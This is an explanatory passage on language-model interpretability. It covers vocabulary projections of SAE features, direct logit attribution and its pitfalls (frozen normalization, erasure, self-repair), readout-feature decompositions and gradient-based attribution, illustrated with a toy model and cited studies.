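The tuned lens did slightly worse than the logit lens on outputs in all four models. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the tuned lens being trained on whole hidden states, which are quite different from a single feature's direction. They also kept the lens's constant b_ℓ when projecting features, which adds the same scores to every feature in a layer.

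The benefit of following the later blocks depends strongly on depth. The output scores below are for the full product, the logit lens, and a shorter version of the product that keeps only the routes through at most one later block. They are from Gemma-3-1B, which has 26 layers, with a smaller dictionary of 16,000 features.

| Layer | Logit lens | At most one block | Full product | Variation of the full product |
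|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.0% | 4.6% | 4.6% | 0.89 |
| 13 | 3.8% | 7.2% | 7.2% | 0.71 |
| 17 | 15.4% | 17.4% | 16.1% | 0.51 |
| 22 | 18.3% | 17.6% | 15.6% | 0.20 |

The last column measures how much a feature's transported direction changes from context to context. It is 0 if the direction is always the same and 1 if the directions average to zero. Near the output, little indirect effect remains to capture, and including it mostly adds noise. Far from the output, the indirect routes matter a lot, but even the better methods find only about one of the 25 tokens at layer 7.

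The figure of 0.89 also limits what can be concluded from the stable token lists. Because the lists agree across text samples, Lee and colleagues argue that a Query Lens explanation is a property of the feature itself. They measured that agreement in GPT-2, but in any model an average can be stable even if it describes few individual cases well. At layer 7 of Gemma, only about a tenth of the transported direction's squared length remains after averaging over contexts, and the rest depends on the prompt.

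Query Lens lists are at least easier to read. GPT-5-nano rated from 0 to 10 how well each list fitted a single theme. The average output-side rating rose from 4.9 to 6.0 for GPT-2 and from 5.1 to 7.0 for Qwen, with similar gains for the Gemma models. But a coherent list can still be wrong, so these ratings are weaker evidence than the output scores.

### Do later layers read features through narrow channels?

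A feature writes the same direction d_i into the stream for every later block, yet different blocks respond to it differently. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because each later layer responds only to the part of a feature that lies in a small subspace, its "channel". They call this the subspace channel hypothesis. In the toy model, the last block reads only the third coordinate, so its channel has one dimension.

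They tested this in GPT-2 Small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions. For each of the 66 pairs of earlier and later layers, they took 1,000 features from the earlier layer, calculated the later layer's response J_k d_i to each, and fitted a linear map from features to responses. They limited each map to 64 dimensions and measured how much the subspaces of different maps overlapped. Maps that ended at the same layer overlapped much more than maps that ended at different layers. Among maps that started at the same layer, the overlap fell as the distance between their end layers grew.

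However, the study's formula compares the column spaces of the maps. If a map W turns a feature into a response, its column space contains the responses the layer can write, and its row space contains the directions the layer reads. High overlap between maps that share a destination therefore shows that a layer writes similar kinds of response to features from different sources, as expected, because it uses the same output weights each time. The hypothesis about reading may still be right, but comparing the row spaces would test it more directly. The 64-dimension limit was also set in advance, so the experiment doesn't show that real channels are that small.

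### Sharp and diffuse features in a large dictionary

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues used projections to ask how many SAE features correspond to something the model could put into words. They projected each feature through the Jacobian lens, as W_U J_ℓ d_i, and computed the excess kurtosis of the scores, which is 0 for a normal distribution. A high value means that the feature mainly affects a few tokens.

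A feature about numeric constraints and ranges has an excess kurtosis of 20.9, higher than 99.9% of features. Its top tokens are "limits", "Limit", the Spanish fragment "lím" and other forms of the same word. It fires on phrases such as "strictly positive" and "in the range of 0, 1", where the model isn't about to write "limit", so the top tokens reflect a concept in the text rather than the next word.

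Some features have sharp projections because they fire just before a particular word and help produce it. Gurnee and colleagues call these motor features. They count a feature as one if, where it fires most strongly, the actual next token is among the top ten tokens in its projection more than 10% of the time.

With motor features excluded, the share of sharply readable features starts to rise about a third of the way through the layers and peaks at roughly 15% of the dictionary. These features are stronger than average when they fire, but they fire less often in the later part of the useful range. The next MLP block amplifies the sharpest features most, and it amplifies the half of the dictionary with the lowest kurtosis about as much as random directions.

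Low-kurtosis features mostly track syntax or other low-level details of the text. One marks the loop variable in a for-loop that counts down, another the first digit of a page range in an academic citation, and a third the section headers in papers written in Markdown. These three have an excess kurtosis between 0.3 and 0.5, and their top tokens are unrelated to what they detect. Each still has a clear meaning, which a reader could identify correctly from the texts on which it fires.

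The 15% depends on the kurtosis cutoff and on how the SAE divides up the hidden state, so it shouldn't be taken as the share of features that are interpretable or that stand for a concept. Gurnee and colleagues note that one SAE feature may mix readable and unreadable parts. A concept without its own token could also produce a diffuse projection.

### Reading a blank projection

A projection can look uninformative because its scores are almost flat or because its top tokens seem unrelated. Flat scores mean the feature has little direct effect on the choice between tokens. If the scores are widely spread but the top tokens look random, the feature does change the logits, but the reader hasn't found the pattern. Feature 4467 would look like this to anyone who read only its top ten tokens. Its kurtosis is also low, so a filter for sharp projections would discard it even though it clearly affects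 whether the next token starts with a space.

After the last block, a feature with a flat projection can't change which tokens the model favors at that position, because only the unembedding matrix still acts on the state. At an earlier layer, such a feature can still affect the output through later blocks, as feature A does. The Jacobian lens includes these indirect effects but averages them over contexts, so a projection through it can be flat because opposite effects in different contexts cancel.

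Some features may act through attention, changing which positions the model attends to rather than directly changing which word it predicts. Liu and Deng looked for such features by multiplying decoder directions by the query and key matrices of the next layer's attention heads. They then calculated how each head would divide its attention if every feature in the dictionary were available as a key. They called a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, its ten best-matching keys received more than 95% of the attention. In Gemma-2-9B, 54% of features were query specialists, compared with 10% in Llama-3.1-8B.

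Real attention never chooses from the whole dictionary, so these percentages are weak evidence of how many features do this in practice. Ablation gives better evidence. In each layer tested, removing a query specialist typically changed the relevant head's attention pattern at least 43 times as much as removing a comparison feature. The researchers again matched the comparison features to the specialists by decoder length but not by activation, which probably inflates the ratio. In the Gemma models, features with semantic projections tended to take part in attention less than other features. Many features whose vocabulary projections show no clear meaning may therefore help determine which earlier words the model uses.

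## Splitting a token's score into contributions

A vocabulary projection gives the scores that a feature adds per unit of activation, on any prompt. To explain one prediction, we also need to know how much each part of the model added to the residual stream on that prompt. Direct logit attribution uses both to split a token's logit into one term per component or feature. The terms add up to the logit, but they cover only direct effects, so a feature that determines the answer through later components can have a term of zero.

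### From a sum of vectors to a sum of scores

The final hidden state is the starting vector h_0 plus what each block wrote, c_1 to c_n. Let w be the token's unembedding row, with the learned scales and any mean subtraction folded in, and let σ be the number by which the final normalization divides the state. Apart from LayerNorm's constant offset, the logit is

z = w · h_L / σ = (w · h_0 + w · c_1 + … + w · c_n) / σ

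The term w · c_k / σ is the direct logit attribution of block k. One can divide it further among the block's attention heads or neurons. For a neuron, Ferrando and colleagues multiply its activation by the dot product of w with the vector the neuron writes.

SAE features fit into the same sum. If an SAE reads the hidden state after layer ℓ, one can replace everything written up to that point with b + Σ a_i d_i + ε:

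z = [w · b + Σ a_i (d_i · w) + w · ε + (terms for the blocks after layer ℓ)] / σ

Each feature's term is its activation times its score in the vocabulary projection, divided by σ. The bias b contributes w · b on every prompt. The term w · ε is the part of the score that the dictionary does not explain. It can be large even if ε is short, because it depends on how far ε points along w.

To explain a logit difference, we set w to one token's row minus the other's. For Paris minus Rome in the toy model, w is (1, −1, 0), which gives the following split.

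| Term | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Feature A, "France" | 2 × 0 | 0 |
| Feature B, "a capital comes next" | 1 × (0.6 − 0.8) | −0.2 |
| Bias and reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Last block | 2 × 1 | +2 |
| Total | | 1.8 |

### Why logit differences are the usual target

Adding the same amount to every token's logit doesn't change the prediction. That amount is included in the attribution of a single logit but cancels in the difference between two tokens' logits. If there is no obvious rival token, researchers often subtract the average logit over the vocabulary instead.

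A logit difference also equals the difference between the two tokens' log probabilities (*Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation*, 2025), so each contribution multiplies the odds. In the toy model, the last block multiplies the odds of Paris over Rome by e², about 7.4, and feature B by about 0.82, which gives odds of about 6 to 1.

A feature's contribution depends on the choice of rival token, because the attribution explains the gap between the two tokens' scores. Feature B raises both Paris and Rome, but it raises Rome slightly more, so its contribution to Paris's lead over Rome is slightly negative. Its contribution would probably be well above zero if the rival were a token such as "the".

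The terms do not add up when converted to probabilities. Starting from even odds, B lowers the probability of Paris by 5 percentage points if we add it before the last block's term, but by 2 points if we add it afterwards. *IG-Lens* (2026) splits the probability exactly across layers by integrating small changes along a path that includes the softmax. For most purposes the logit difference is simpler, and it doesn't depend on a choice of path.

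### Freezing the normalization scale

The split fixes the divisor σ at its value for the given prompt. This works for describing a single run, since every term has the same divisor. It is a problem when a term is used to predict the effect of removing its component, because removing a vector from the state usually changes σ too.

Suppose the toy model used RMSNorm with all learned scales equal to 1. The final state (2.6, 0.8, 2) has a root mean square of 1.95, so the logit difference is 0.92 and B's term is −0.10. If we remove B's vector from the final state but hold the last block's output fixed, the state becomes (2, 0, 2), its root mean square falls to 1.63, and the logit difference rises to 1.22. This rise is 0.30, compared with the 0.10 expected from the frozen-scale attribution, mostly because dividing by a smaller root mean square enlarges the remaining terms.

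Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, write this as a formula. If σ becomes σ′ after the removal and nothing else in the model reacts, then

change in logit = (σ/σ′ − 1) · z + (σ/σ′) · (change in the component's direct effect)

The first term can be large because it multiplies the whole logit, whereas the second involves just one component's share.

The resulting errors are large in real models. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compared the attribution of attention heads with their directly measured effect on the logits when the normalization was free to change. The average gap was 49% of the average effect (confidence interval 30–66%). In a version of the model fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm, the gap was zero. Attribution in a model with LayerNorm therefore correctly describes how the logit was put together, but only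 roughly predicts even the direct effect of removing a head.

### Large terms that cancel

A final difference of 2 logits may be the sum of many much larger positive and negative terms. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found that, across 18 models, the contributions against the predicted token totaled a median of seven times the net result.

A statement such as "ten components explain 90% of the prediction" can refer to 90% of the net score or 90% of the positive total, so two studies can report very different circuit sizes from the same attributions. Suppose the positive contributions add up to 8 logits and the negative ones to −7, for a net of 1. The largest positive components need to supply only 0.9 logits to reach 90% of the net, but 7.2 to reach 90% of the positive total. On one model, *Through the Looking Glass* counted tens of components by the first standard and a quarter of all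 the model's components by the second.

The first standard makes the prediction look simpler than it is, because the few components it selects would produce the right score only if the thousands of others kept cancelling one another out. It is still useful for finding the largest contributors.

### The decisive feature with a score of zero

Feature A scores zero in this split because the split credits the last block, which reads A and writes the 2 logits for Paris. A reader who ranks features by direct attribution would therefore discard A, even though ablating it makes the toy model predict Rome.

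Real models pass information along in the same way. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studied how models learn labels from examples in the prompt. In a Qwen model, 14 attention heads carried half of the direct change in the margin between two labels, and 46 heads carried 80%. Copying heads in the last six layers wrote most of this, but they were copying label information that earlier parts of the model had already collected. Direct attribution credits the last component to write the information, so the researchers had to trace it back to its source by other means. (Gradient attribution, the subject of the next section, estimates indirect effects as well.)

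### Later layers that erase earlier ones

Direct attribution also assumes that a vector stays in the residual stream once a component has written it. Suppose the toy model had another late block that erased B's output by writing (−0.6, −0.8, 0). B would keep its score of −0.2, the new block would score +0.2, and the total would be correct. But ablating B would leave the logits unchanged, because the new block would then have nothing to erase.

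Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a case like this in a four-layer language model. They used the projection ratio, a · b / ‖b‖², to measure how much of a head's output b remains in a later state a. The ratio is 1 if all of b remains and 0 if none does. For one head in the first layer, it stayed near 1 for two layers and then fell to about 0.12. Six of the eight heads in the third layer wrote in the opposite direction, and together they removed a median of 90.7% of the early head's output. When the researchers took that output out of the vectors these heads copy, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so the heads were responding to what the early head had written.

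On average across many positions, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the early head's apparent contribution to the difference in score between the top two tokens. The researchers then built prompts on which the early head seemed important. For "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", direct attribution credited the head with favouring "bottom" over "top". But the head received the same credit when they replaced its input with unrelated text. Four other heads with high attributions lost much of their credit in the same test.

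This was a single head in a very small model, but partial erasure is also common in larger ones. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers write during ordinary runs. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the average cosine similarity was about −0.2, and in some pairs of layers it was as low as −0.4. If both layers write vectors of equal length, a cosine of −0.2 means the second layer cancels a fifth of what the first one wrote. The pattern was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers and absent from GPT-2 and the Phi models.

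Changing the size of one layer's contribution showed that the next layer responds to it. When the researchers doubled the contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and when they reduced it, the opposition weakened roughly in proportion. Among the directions in which the first layer wrote most, the next layer cancelled some almost completely and reinforced others by about half.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer produces several candidate features and the next layer removes those that don't fit the context, but they did not test this directly. If they are right, an SAE applied to a single layer will find some features that the next layer removes, and the direct attributions of those features will overstate how much they matter. One could check for this by measuring how much of a feature's direction remains after the next layer.

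### Components that compensate for an ablation

Ablating a layer often lowers the logit of the model's top token by less than the layer directly contributed. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found this for most layers of a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts and replacing one layer's output with its output on a different prompt. We would expect the logit to fall by at least the direct contribution, since ablation also removes the layer's indirect effects.

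Later layers compensated for the missing attention layer in two ways. In some examples, a later attention layer contributed much more than before. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top token's logit, also lowered it less when the attention layer that raised it was missing. At middle depths, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, they accounted for 92% of the variance in how the direct contributions changed. The model had been trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, so dropout could not have caused this compensation.

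Rushing and Nanda extended this to single attention heads and ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it varied widely between prompts, and sometimes the correct token's logit rose after the ablation.

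Part of the effect comes from the normalization. Heads often write in roughly the same direction as the rest of the state, so removing one shortens the state, and the normalization then enlarges the remaining contributions. On average, this rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect across many layers, though Rushing and Nanda call the figure only a rough indication. Setting a head's output to zero changes the scale the most, so they recommend replacing it with the head's output on another text, or freezing the normalization during the ablation.

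Another part of self-repair comes from neurons that erase some of a head's output. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the head's direct effect is 1, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few such neurons often accounted for much of the self-repair in the last MLP layer, and that which neurons did so varied from prompt to prompt. They doubted that self-repair would have a single explanation.

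Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does. In their view, no component switches on when another fails. Some components oppose the signal all the time, and ablation simply gives them less to oppose. To test this, they changed the signal gradually. They gave four models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed only in the claimed fact, and found one or two neurons per model that carried 53–57% of the verdict. They then moved these neurons along a scale λ, from their normal value (λ = 1) through a neutral midpoint (0) to their value on the opposite statement (−1). A later component's contribution E to the verdict followed a straight line:

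E(λ) = own + γλ

A component with a negative γ is a "counterweight". For example, a component with own = 0.5 and γ = −1.5 contributes −1 in the normal run and +0.5 at the midpoint. An ablation that moves the signal to the midpoint therefore raises the component's contribution by 1.5 logits. This looks like compensation for the ablation, although the component's rule hasn't changed.

Of the 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at intermediate values with a median error of 9% of each component's range. The normalization accounted for at most 4.5% of the response here, far less than in the earlier work. The two findings are compatible because deleting a head usually makes the state much shorter, while swapping a neuron to its opposite value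 need not.

This is good evidence that much of the apparent repair was opposition already present before the ablation, but it doesn't show that the same holds for ablations in general. The study covers one true-or-false task and a set of heads in GPT-2 Small, and the components in its main test were selected because they write words related to truth or falsity. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) ablates heads that retrieve information in GPT-2 XL and separates the response of a known set of suppressing heads from that of other components. With ten heads removed, the other components contributed 0.51 of the 0.97 logits recovered. With twenty or more removed, they contributed at least twice as much as the suppressing heads. Some of them may be unidentified counterweights, since the study reports only their combined change.

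A head can have a direct contribution of 0.5 and an ablation effect of 0.2 without either measurement being wrong. The direct contribution measures what the head added to the logit, and the ablation effect measures how much the logit would fall without the head. So a component with a small ablation effect may still have contributed to the logit.

### Splitting the token's row instead

A logit is the dot product of the hidden state and the token's unembedding row, so one can split either vector. All the attributions so far split the hidden state. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) splits the row instead. This is useful because a token such as "bug" has one row for all its meanings, while "London" and its Chinese equivalent have separate rows for the same meaning.

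They train an SAE on the rows of the unembedding matrix, so its features are directions shared by many tokens. To distinguish them from the features of a hidden state, He and colleagues call them readout features. The row of token v becomes

W_U[v] = μ + Σ_j q_{v,j} f_j + r_v

where μ is the average row, f_j is the direction of readout feature j, q_{v,j} says how much of it the row contains, and r_v is what the dictionary fails to reproduce. Let s be the state that a lens finally multiplies by the unembedding matrix. The logit difference between tokens A and B is then

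Σ_j (q_{A,j} − q_{B,j}) (f_j · s) + (r_A − r_B) · s

The average row cancels. Each term of the sum is one readout feature's contribution, and the last part is the residual, which He et al. always report.

In the toy model, the average row is (0.5, 0.5, 0). A dictionary could represent Paris by the direction (0.71, −0.71, 0) and Rome by its opposite, each with a coefficient of 0.71. For the final state (2.6, 0.8, 2), each feature adds 0.9 to the difference between the Paris and Rome scores, which again totals 1.8. We learn nothing new from this split because, with only two tokens, there is little for them to share.

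The split is more informative in a real vocabulary. On the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit lens in Qwen3.5-2B gives "bug" a lead of 20.37 over "insect". The readout features account for 20.43 of this and the residual for −0.06. The main contributions come from features for software defects, whose typical tokens include "defect", "crash" and "debug". When the prompt is about a tiny crawling creature, features for mosquitoes and bees support "bug" instead.

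A plot with half a dozen bars shows only the largest contributions. Each row may use up to 256 readout features, and in Qwen3.5-2B it takes a median of 76 to reach 80% of the total absolute contribution.

We can also split both vectors at once. If feature i of a hidden state has direction d_i, its effect through readout feature j is a_i (q_{A,j} − q_{B,j}) (f_j · d_i) / σ, with the learned scales applied to d_i. He and colleagues did this with whole layers instead of SAE features. For the prompt "The source has not been checked yet. The appropriate next action is to", ordinary direct attribution gives the last layer of Qwen3.5-2B only 0.7 logits in favour of "verify" over "assume". Splitting the rows shows that features related to verification add 3.5 logits in that layer, but other features cancel most of this.

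### How well the readout features work

The residual makes the equation exact even when the dictionary is poor, so the dictionary should be judged by how much its features explain without the residual. He and colleagues count a logit difference as covered if the features alone predict the right sign and the error is less than half of the true value. Across six models, the features covered 72–81% of logit differences, 8.9 to 17.3 percentage points more than the best of six simpler methods for each model. These methods included clustering the rows and reconstructing a direction from its nearest rows.

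Coverage rose from 23% for the smallest differences between the two tokens' scores to 97% for the largest, while the average error stayed at about 0.7 logits. The method is therefore least reliable when the two scores are nearly equal, and those are often the cases people most want to explain.

A harder test replaces the whole unembedding matrix with its reconstruction and checks whether the top token stays the same. The top token stayed the same on about 90% of states for Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B, but on only 33% for Gemma-4-E2B, even though the Gemma dictionary explained 83% of the variance in the rows, close to the 86% for Qwen3.5-9B. A smaller Gemma dictionary explained less of the variance but kept the top token on 62% of states. Small errors in the rows can evidently change the top token if they lie along directions that are large in the hidden state.

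To test whether the contributions separate the meanings of a word, He and colleagues used sentences with labelled word senses. They used training examples to pick eight readout features for each sense, then assigned each new sentence to the sense whose features contributed most. The table gives the average accuracy over senses.

| Information used | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-9B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
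|---|---|---|---|
| Eight readout features per sense | 89.9% | 92.3% | 79.8% |
| All readout contributions | 94.7% | 97.0% | 89.2% |
| The whole state | 95.8% | 97.1% | 92.0% |
| Eight features, shuffled training labels | 40.8% | 40.7% | 42.2% |

The token's row is the same in every sentence, so all the information about its sense comes from the hidden state. The results show that a few readout features keep most of this information in a form people can inspect, but not that the model uses those features to predict the next word.

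He and colleagues also removed single readout directions from the state and rescored it. The drop in the logit difference tracked the predicted contribution with an r² between 0.83 and 0.93, compared with at most 0.06 for randomly chosen features. In the Qwen models, the drops were about 1.3 to 1.7 times as large as predicted. The directions of different readout features overlap, so removing one also removes part of the others.

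This check is narrower than an ordinary ablation. The researchers changed the state only at the final multiplication, after every layer had run, so the change could not affect any layer's output. The check tests whether the bars in a plot accurately represent the arithmetic, but not whether the model relied on a concept earlier.

Individual readout features also depend on the training run. When He and colleagues trained new dictionaries for Qwen3.5-2B from different random starting points, a new run recovered 72–75% of the tokens on which two others agreed for the same comparison. The matching directions were often not very similar. It is therefore safer to conclude that features for software defects support this score than to attribute that support to one numbered feature.

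### The text behind a fitted lens

Readout features belong to the unembedding matrix, not to any lens, so we can use them to compare lenses that give different answers. He et al. did this to study how a lens's readings depend on the text used to fit it. They fitted separate Jacobian lenses on English, Chinese and German web text and applied them to the same hidden states from 80 prompts (90 when comparing English with German). They also tried a regression-based lens related to the tuned lens. The table gives the range over four layers. The dominant readout feature is the one with the largest contribution, positive or negative, to the score of a lens's top token.

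| Model and lenses | Different top token | Same dominant readout feature |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, Jacobian, English and Chinese | 51–80% | 26–75% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, Jacobian, English and German | 29–80% | 36–81% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, regression, English and Chinese | 24–94% | 11–72% |
| Ministral-3-8B, Jacobian, English and Chinese | 64–100% | 44–78% |
| Ministral-3-8B, Jacobian, two sets of English texts | 1–8% | 96–99% |
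| Ministral-3-8B, Jacobian, two sets of Chinese texts | 2–10% | 84–99% |

The last two rows show that chance differences between text samples are not the main cause. The disagreement in Qwen also persisted with 300 texts per lens instead of 100. On 39 of the 80 Qwen prompts, the English lens gave mostly Latin-script readings across the tested layers, while the Chinese lens gave mostly Chinese-script readings.

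For a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, the English lens gave "London" as the top token at layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, while the Chinese lens gave the Chinese word for London. The same readout feature contributed most to both scores. When the two lenses gave different top tokens, the same feature contributed most to both in 44% of cases for Qwen and about 60% for Ministral.

A dominant feature shared by two lenses could be generic and support many tokens, so it is better to compare the full pattern of contributions. The English and Chinese lenses' patterns had an average cosine similarity of about 0.70, compared with below 0.10 for different concepts from the same type of task. The two lenses therefore pick up much of the same content but map it to different words. However, Ministral lenses fitted on the same language reached 0.98–0.99, so the fitting text affects how much each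 feature contributes as well as which token scores highest.

These results weaken one common argument that a model "thinks in English", which is that a fitted lens shows English words while the model works on a Chinese prompt. The English may come from the text used to fit the lens. The logit-lens studies of English in the middle layers avoid this problem because the logit lens isn't fitted on any text, though it shows only the part of the state that lines up with the unembedding rows. Interventions show that the "big" and "long" directions found with the Jacobian lens influence the Chinese answer, but their English names come from the lens, and a lens fitted on Chinese might have given similar directions Chinese names. A claim about the model's internal language should at least hold up after refitting the lens on text in the other language.

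## Estimating a feature's effect with gradients

Direct logit attribution gives feature A ("France") a score of zero, even though removing it changes the toy model's answer to "Rome". Gradient attribution includes such indirect effects. It uses the slope of the output at the current hidden state to predict how the output would change if a feature's activation changed, and a single backward pass is enough to score every feature. The method treats the slope as constant over the whole change, so the prediction can be badly wrong when the change is large.

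### What the exact answer costs

Let F be the quantity to explain, such as a logit difference, written as a function of the hidden state h at one layer and token position. The exact effect of feature i is the drop in F when one ablates the feature and reruns the rest of the model:

E_i = F(h) − F(h − a_i d_i)

A positive effect means that the feature supports the output. Measuring each feature's effect takes a separate run. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. Setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing, so a 20-token prompt needs at most about 6,000 runs instead of 680 million. That is feasible for one prompt but not for thousands.

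Setting features to their average instead of zero changes inactive features too, so they can no longer be skipped. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, compare each feature with its average and typically use an SAE with 2 million features. They consider exact ablation of all these features too computationally intensive.

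### The first-order estimate

Let g be the gradient of F with respect to h, a vector with one slope per coordinate. A small change δ in the hidden state changes F by about g · δ. Ablating feature i means δ = −a_i d_i, so

E_i ≈ a_i (g · d_i)

If the feature moves to some baseline value a_i⁰ instead of zero, the activation is replaced by the size of the change:

(a_i − a_i⁰)(g · d_i)

Backpropagation, which is also used to train the model, computes g for every layer and position in one backward pass. Estimating each feature's effect then takes only a dot product. Neel Nanda proposed this estimate for interpreting language models and called it attribution patching. Researchers had already used similar estimates to prune neural networks.

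At the final hidden state, with the normalization frozen, g is the token's unembedding row divided by σ, and the formula reduces to direct logit attribution. At earlier layers, g also contains the slopes of all the later blocks. The Jacobian lens uses the same kind of slope but averages it over many prompts.

In the toy model, F is the Paris logit minus the Rome logit. At the state (0.6, 0.8, 2), the last block adds 2 to the Paris logit for each unit of the third coordinate, so g = (1, −1, 2).

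| Feature | Activation | g · d_i | Gradient attribution | Exact ablation effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, "France" | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| B, "a capital comes next" | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The estimate for B is exact because B reaches the logits only through additions. The estimate for A is twice the true value because the gradient measures only the slope at the start, while the block switches off halfway through the change. The attributions add up to 3.8, but the logit difference is 1.8, so, unlike the terms of direct logit attribution, they do not divide the output into shares.

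### Choosing the target and the baseline

F can be a logit, a logit difference, or the log-probability of a token or a whole completion. The log-probability doesn't require choosing a second token, but it passes through softmax, which flattens out when the model is confident. With Paris at 86%, the slope of its log-probability is only 0.14 times that of the logit difference. A's attribution becomes 0.57 and its exact effect 0.65. The estimate is now much closer to the exact effect, but only because two errors nearly cancel. The block's threshold makes the estimate too high, and softmax makes it too low. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) use the log-probability and point out that the logit difference may make gradient methods look more accurate than they are, because it is linear in the final logits. The logit difference also depends on the choice of second token, which is awkward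 when several continuations are plausible.

The baseline determines what the score is relative to. Zero compares the feature with its absence, and the average compares it with ordinary text. A baseline from another prompt helps to explain why the model answers two prompts differently. If the other prompt is about Italy, an "Italy" feature that is inactive on the France prompt can also get a score, since its activation would rise from zero. The baseline affects accuracy too, because it sets the size of the change. For feature A:

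| Baseline activation | Change | Estimated effect | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

A feature has a separate attribution at each position where it is active. The sum of these attributions estimates the effect of removing the feature everywhere, since first-order effects are additive. Templeton and colleagues ablated features at one position at a time, whereas Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged the attribution over all the prompt's tokens. To study one behaviour, they also subtracted the attribution for a completion that lacks the behaviour but follows the same prompt, so that whatever the two completions share mostly cancels.

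If F is a loss, a helpful feature has a negative slope, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing reverse the sign to give helpful features positive values. Averaging over prompts can also hide a feature whose positive and negative effects cancel, as in the Jacobian lens. Kramár and colleagues take absolute values before averaging, which prevents the cancellation but loses the direction of the feature's effect.

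The gradient alone, g · d_i, can be large for a feature whose activation is zero. Such a feature contributed nothing to this output but might change it if someone activated it. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore recommend gradients for finding features to steer with and attribution for finding features that caused a completion. Their own attribution formula doesn't fully separate these two kinds of feature, because it replaces the SAE's activation with the dot product of the hidden state and d_i, which can be large for an inactive feature whose direction overlaps with those of active ones.

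### Keeping the reconstruction error

Like ablation, the gradient estimate leaves the reconstruction error ε in the hidden state. It treats ε as a constant and evaluates g at the model's real hidden state. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) points out that the encoder then affects only the size of the change, so even the jump at a JumpReLU threshold does not distort the gradient.

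The error also has an attribution, g · ε, and a list of top features that leaves it out can miss a large part of what the model relies on. In *RelP*, Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) selected SAE features that help the small model Pythia-70M match verbs to their subjects. Removing the error terms of the residual stream severely reduced performance, while removing those of the attention and MLP outputs reduced it less.

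### Early tests on Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues compared attribution with ablation on prompts that require an intermediate inference. They used an SAE with about a million features and a baseline of zero. The first prompt was "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", and they measured each feature's effect on the logit of "sad" minus that of "happy". The top two features by either method were one for needing to be alone and one for sadness. The model had apparently begun to infer the emotion by the middle layer while still using what John said.

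To complete the second prompt, the model had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and the target was "Sacramento" minus "Albany". The five features with the largest ablation effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The same five had the highest attribution scores, in a different order. Most of them would be hard to find by looking at the most active features, since the Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation on the prompt, the California feature 97th and the Los Angeles feature 162nd.

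Eight of the ten features with the highest attribution were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with three of the ten most active features. Across the two prompts, the correlation with the ablation effect was about 0.81 for attribution and 0.12 for activation.

The researchers then asked the model for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, an answer that begins with "Boston". The Kobe Bryant and Lakers features still came first, followed by features for rivalry and competition, but the California and Los Angeles features now had little effect. This suggests that the method found steps in answering the particular question, not just features related to Bryant.

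Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked. With some other rival tokens, the top features concerned trivia questions or places in general, and on some other prompts the top features concerned only the words of the input or the output. The correlation is also little evidence that the estimates are the right size. If every attribution were twice the exact effect, as A's is in the toy model, the correlation would still be 1.

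### How far the straight line holds

Guo and colleagues tested the size and sign of the estimates more directly, using SAEs for GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B on tasks that ranged from country capitals to simple arithmetic. For very small steering steps, the median ratio of the measured slope to the predicted slope was between 1.000 and 1.001 in all four models. This agreement is almost guaranteed, because a gradient is the slope for very small steps.

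Larger changes are a better test of the estimate. When steering changed a feature by as much as its maximum observed activation, the estimate still had the right sign for nearly all features. At five times that strength, it was off by more than half of the measured effect for most of them. Templeton and colleagues typically steered with values of up to ten times the maximum, so gradients are a poor guide to steering that strong. For ablations of single features, the estimate had the right sign in 91–97% of cases where the ablation had any effect.

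The type of component matters as well. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared gradient estimates with real patching and found these median errors:

| Component | GPT-2 Small | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head | 5.1% | 4.1% |
| Neuron, before its nonlinear function | 32.8% | 35.2% |
| Whole residual stream at one position | 42.1% | 45.4% |

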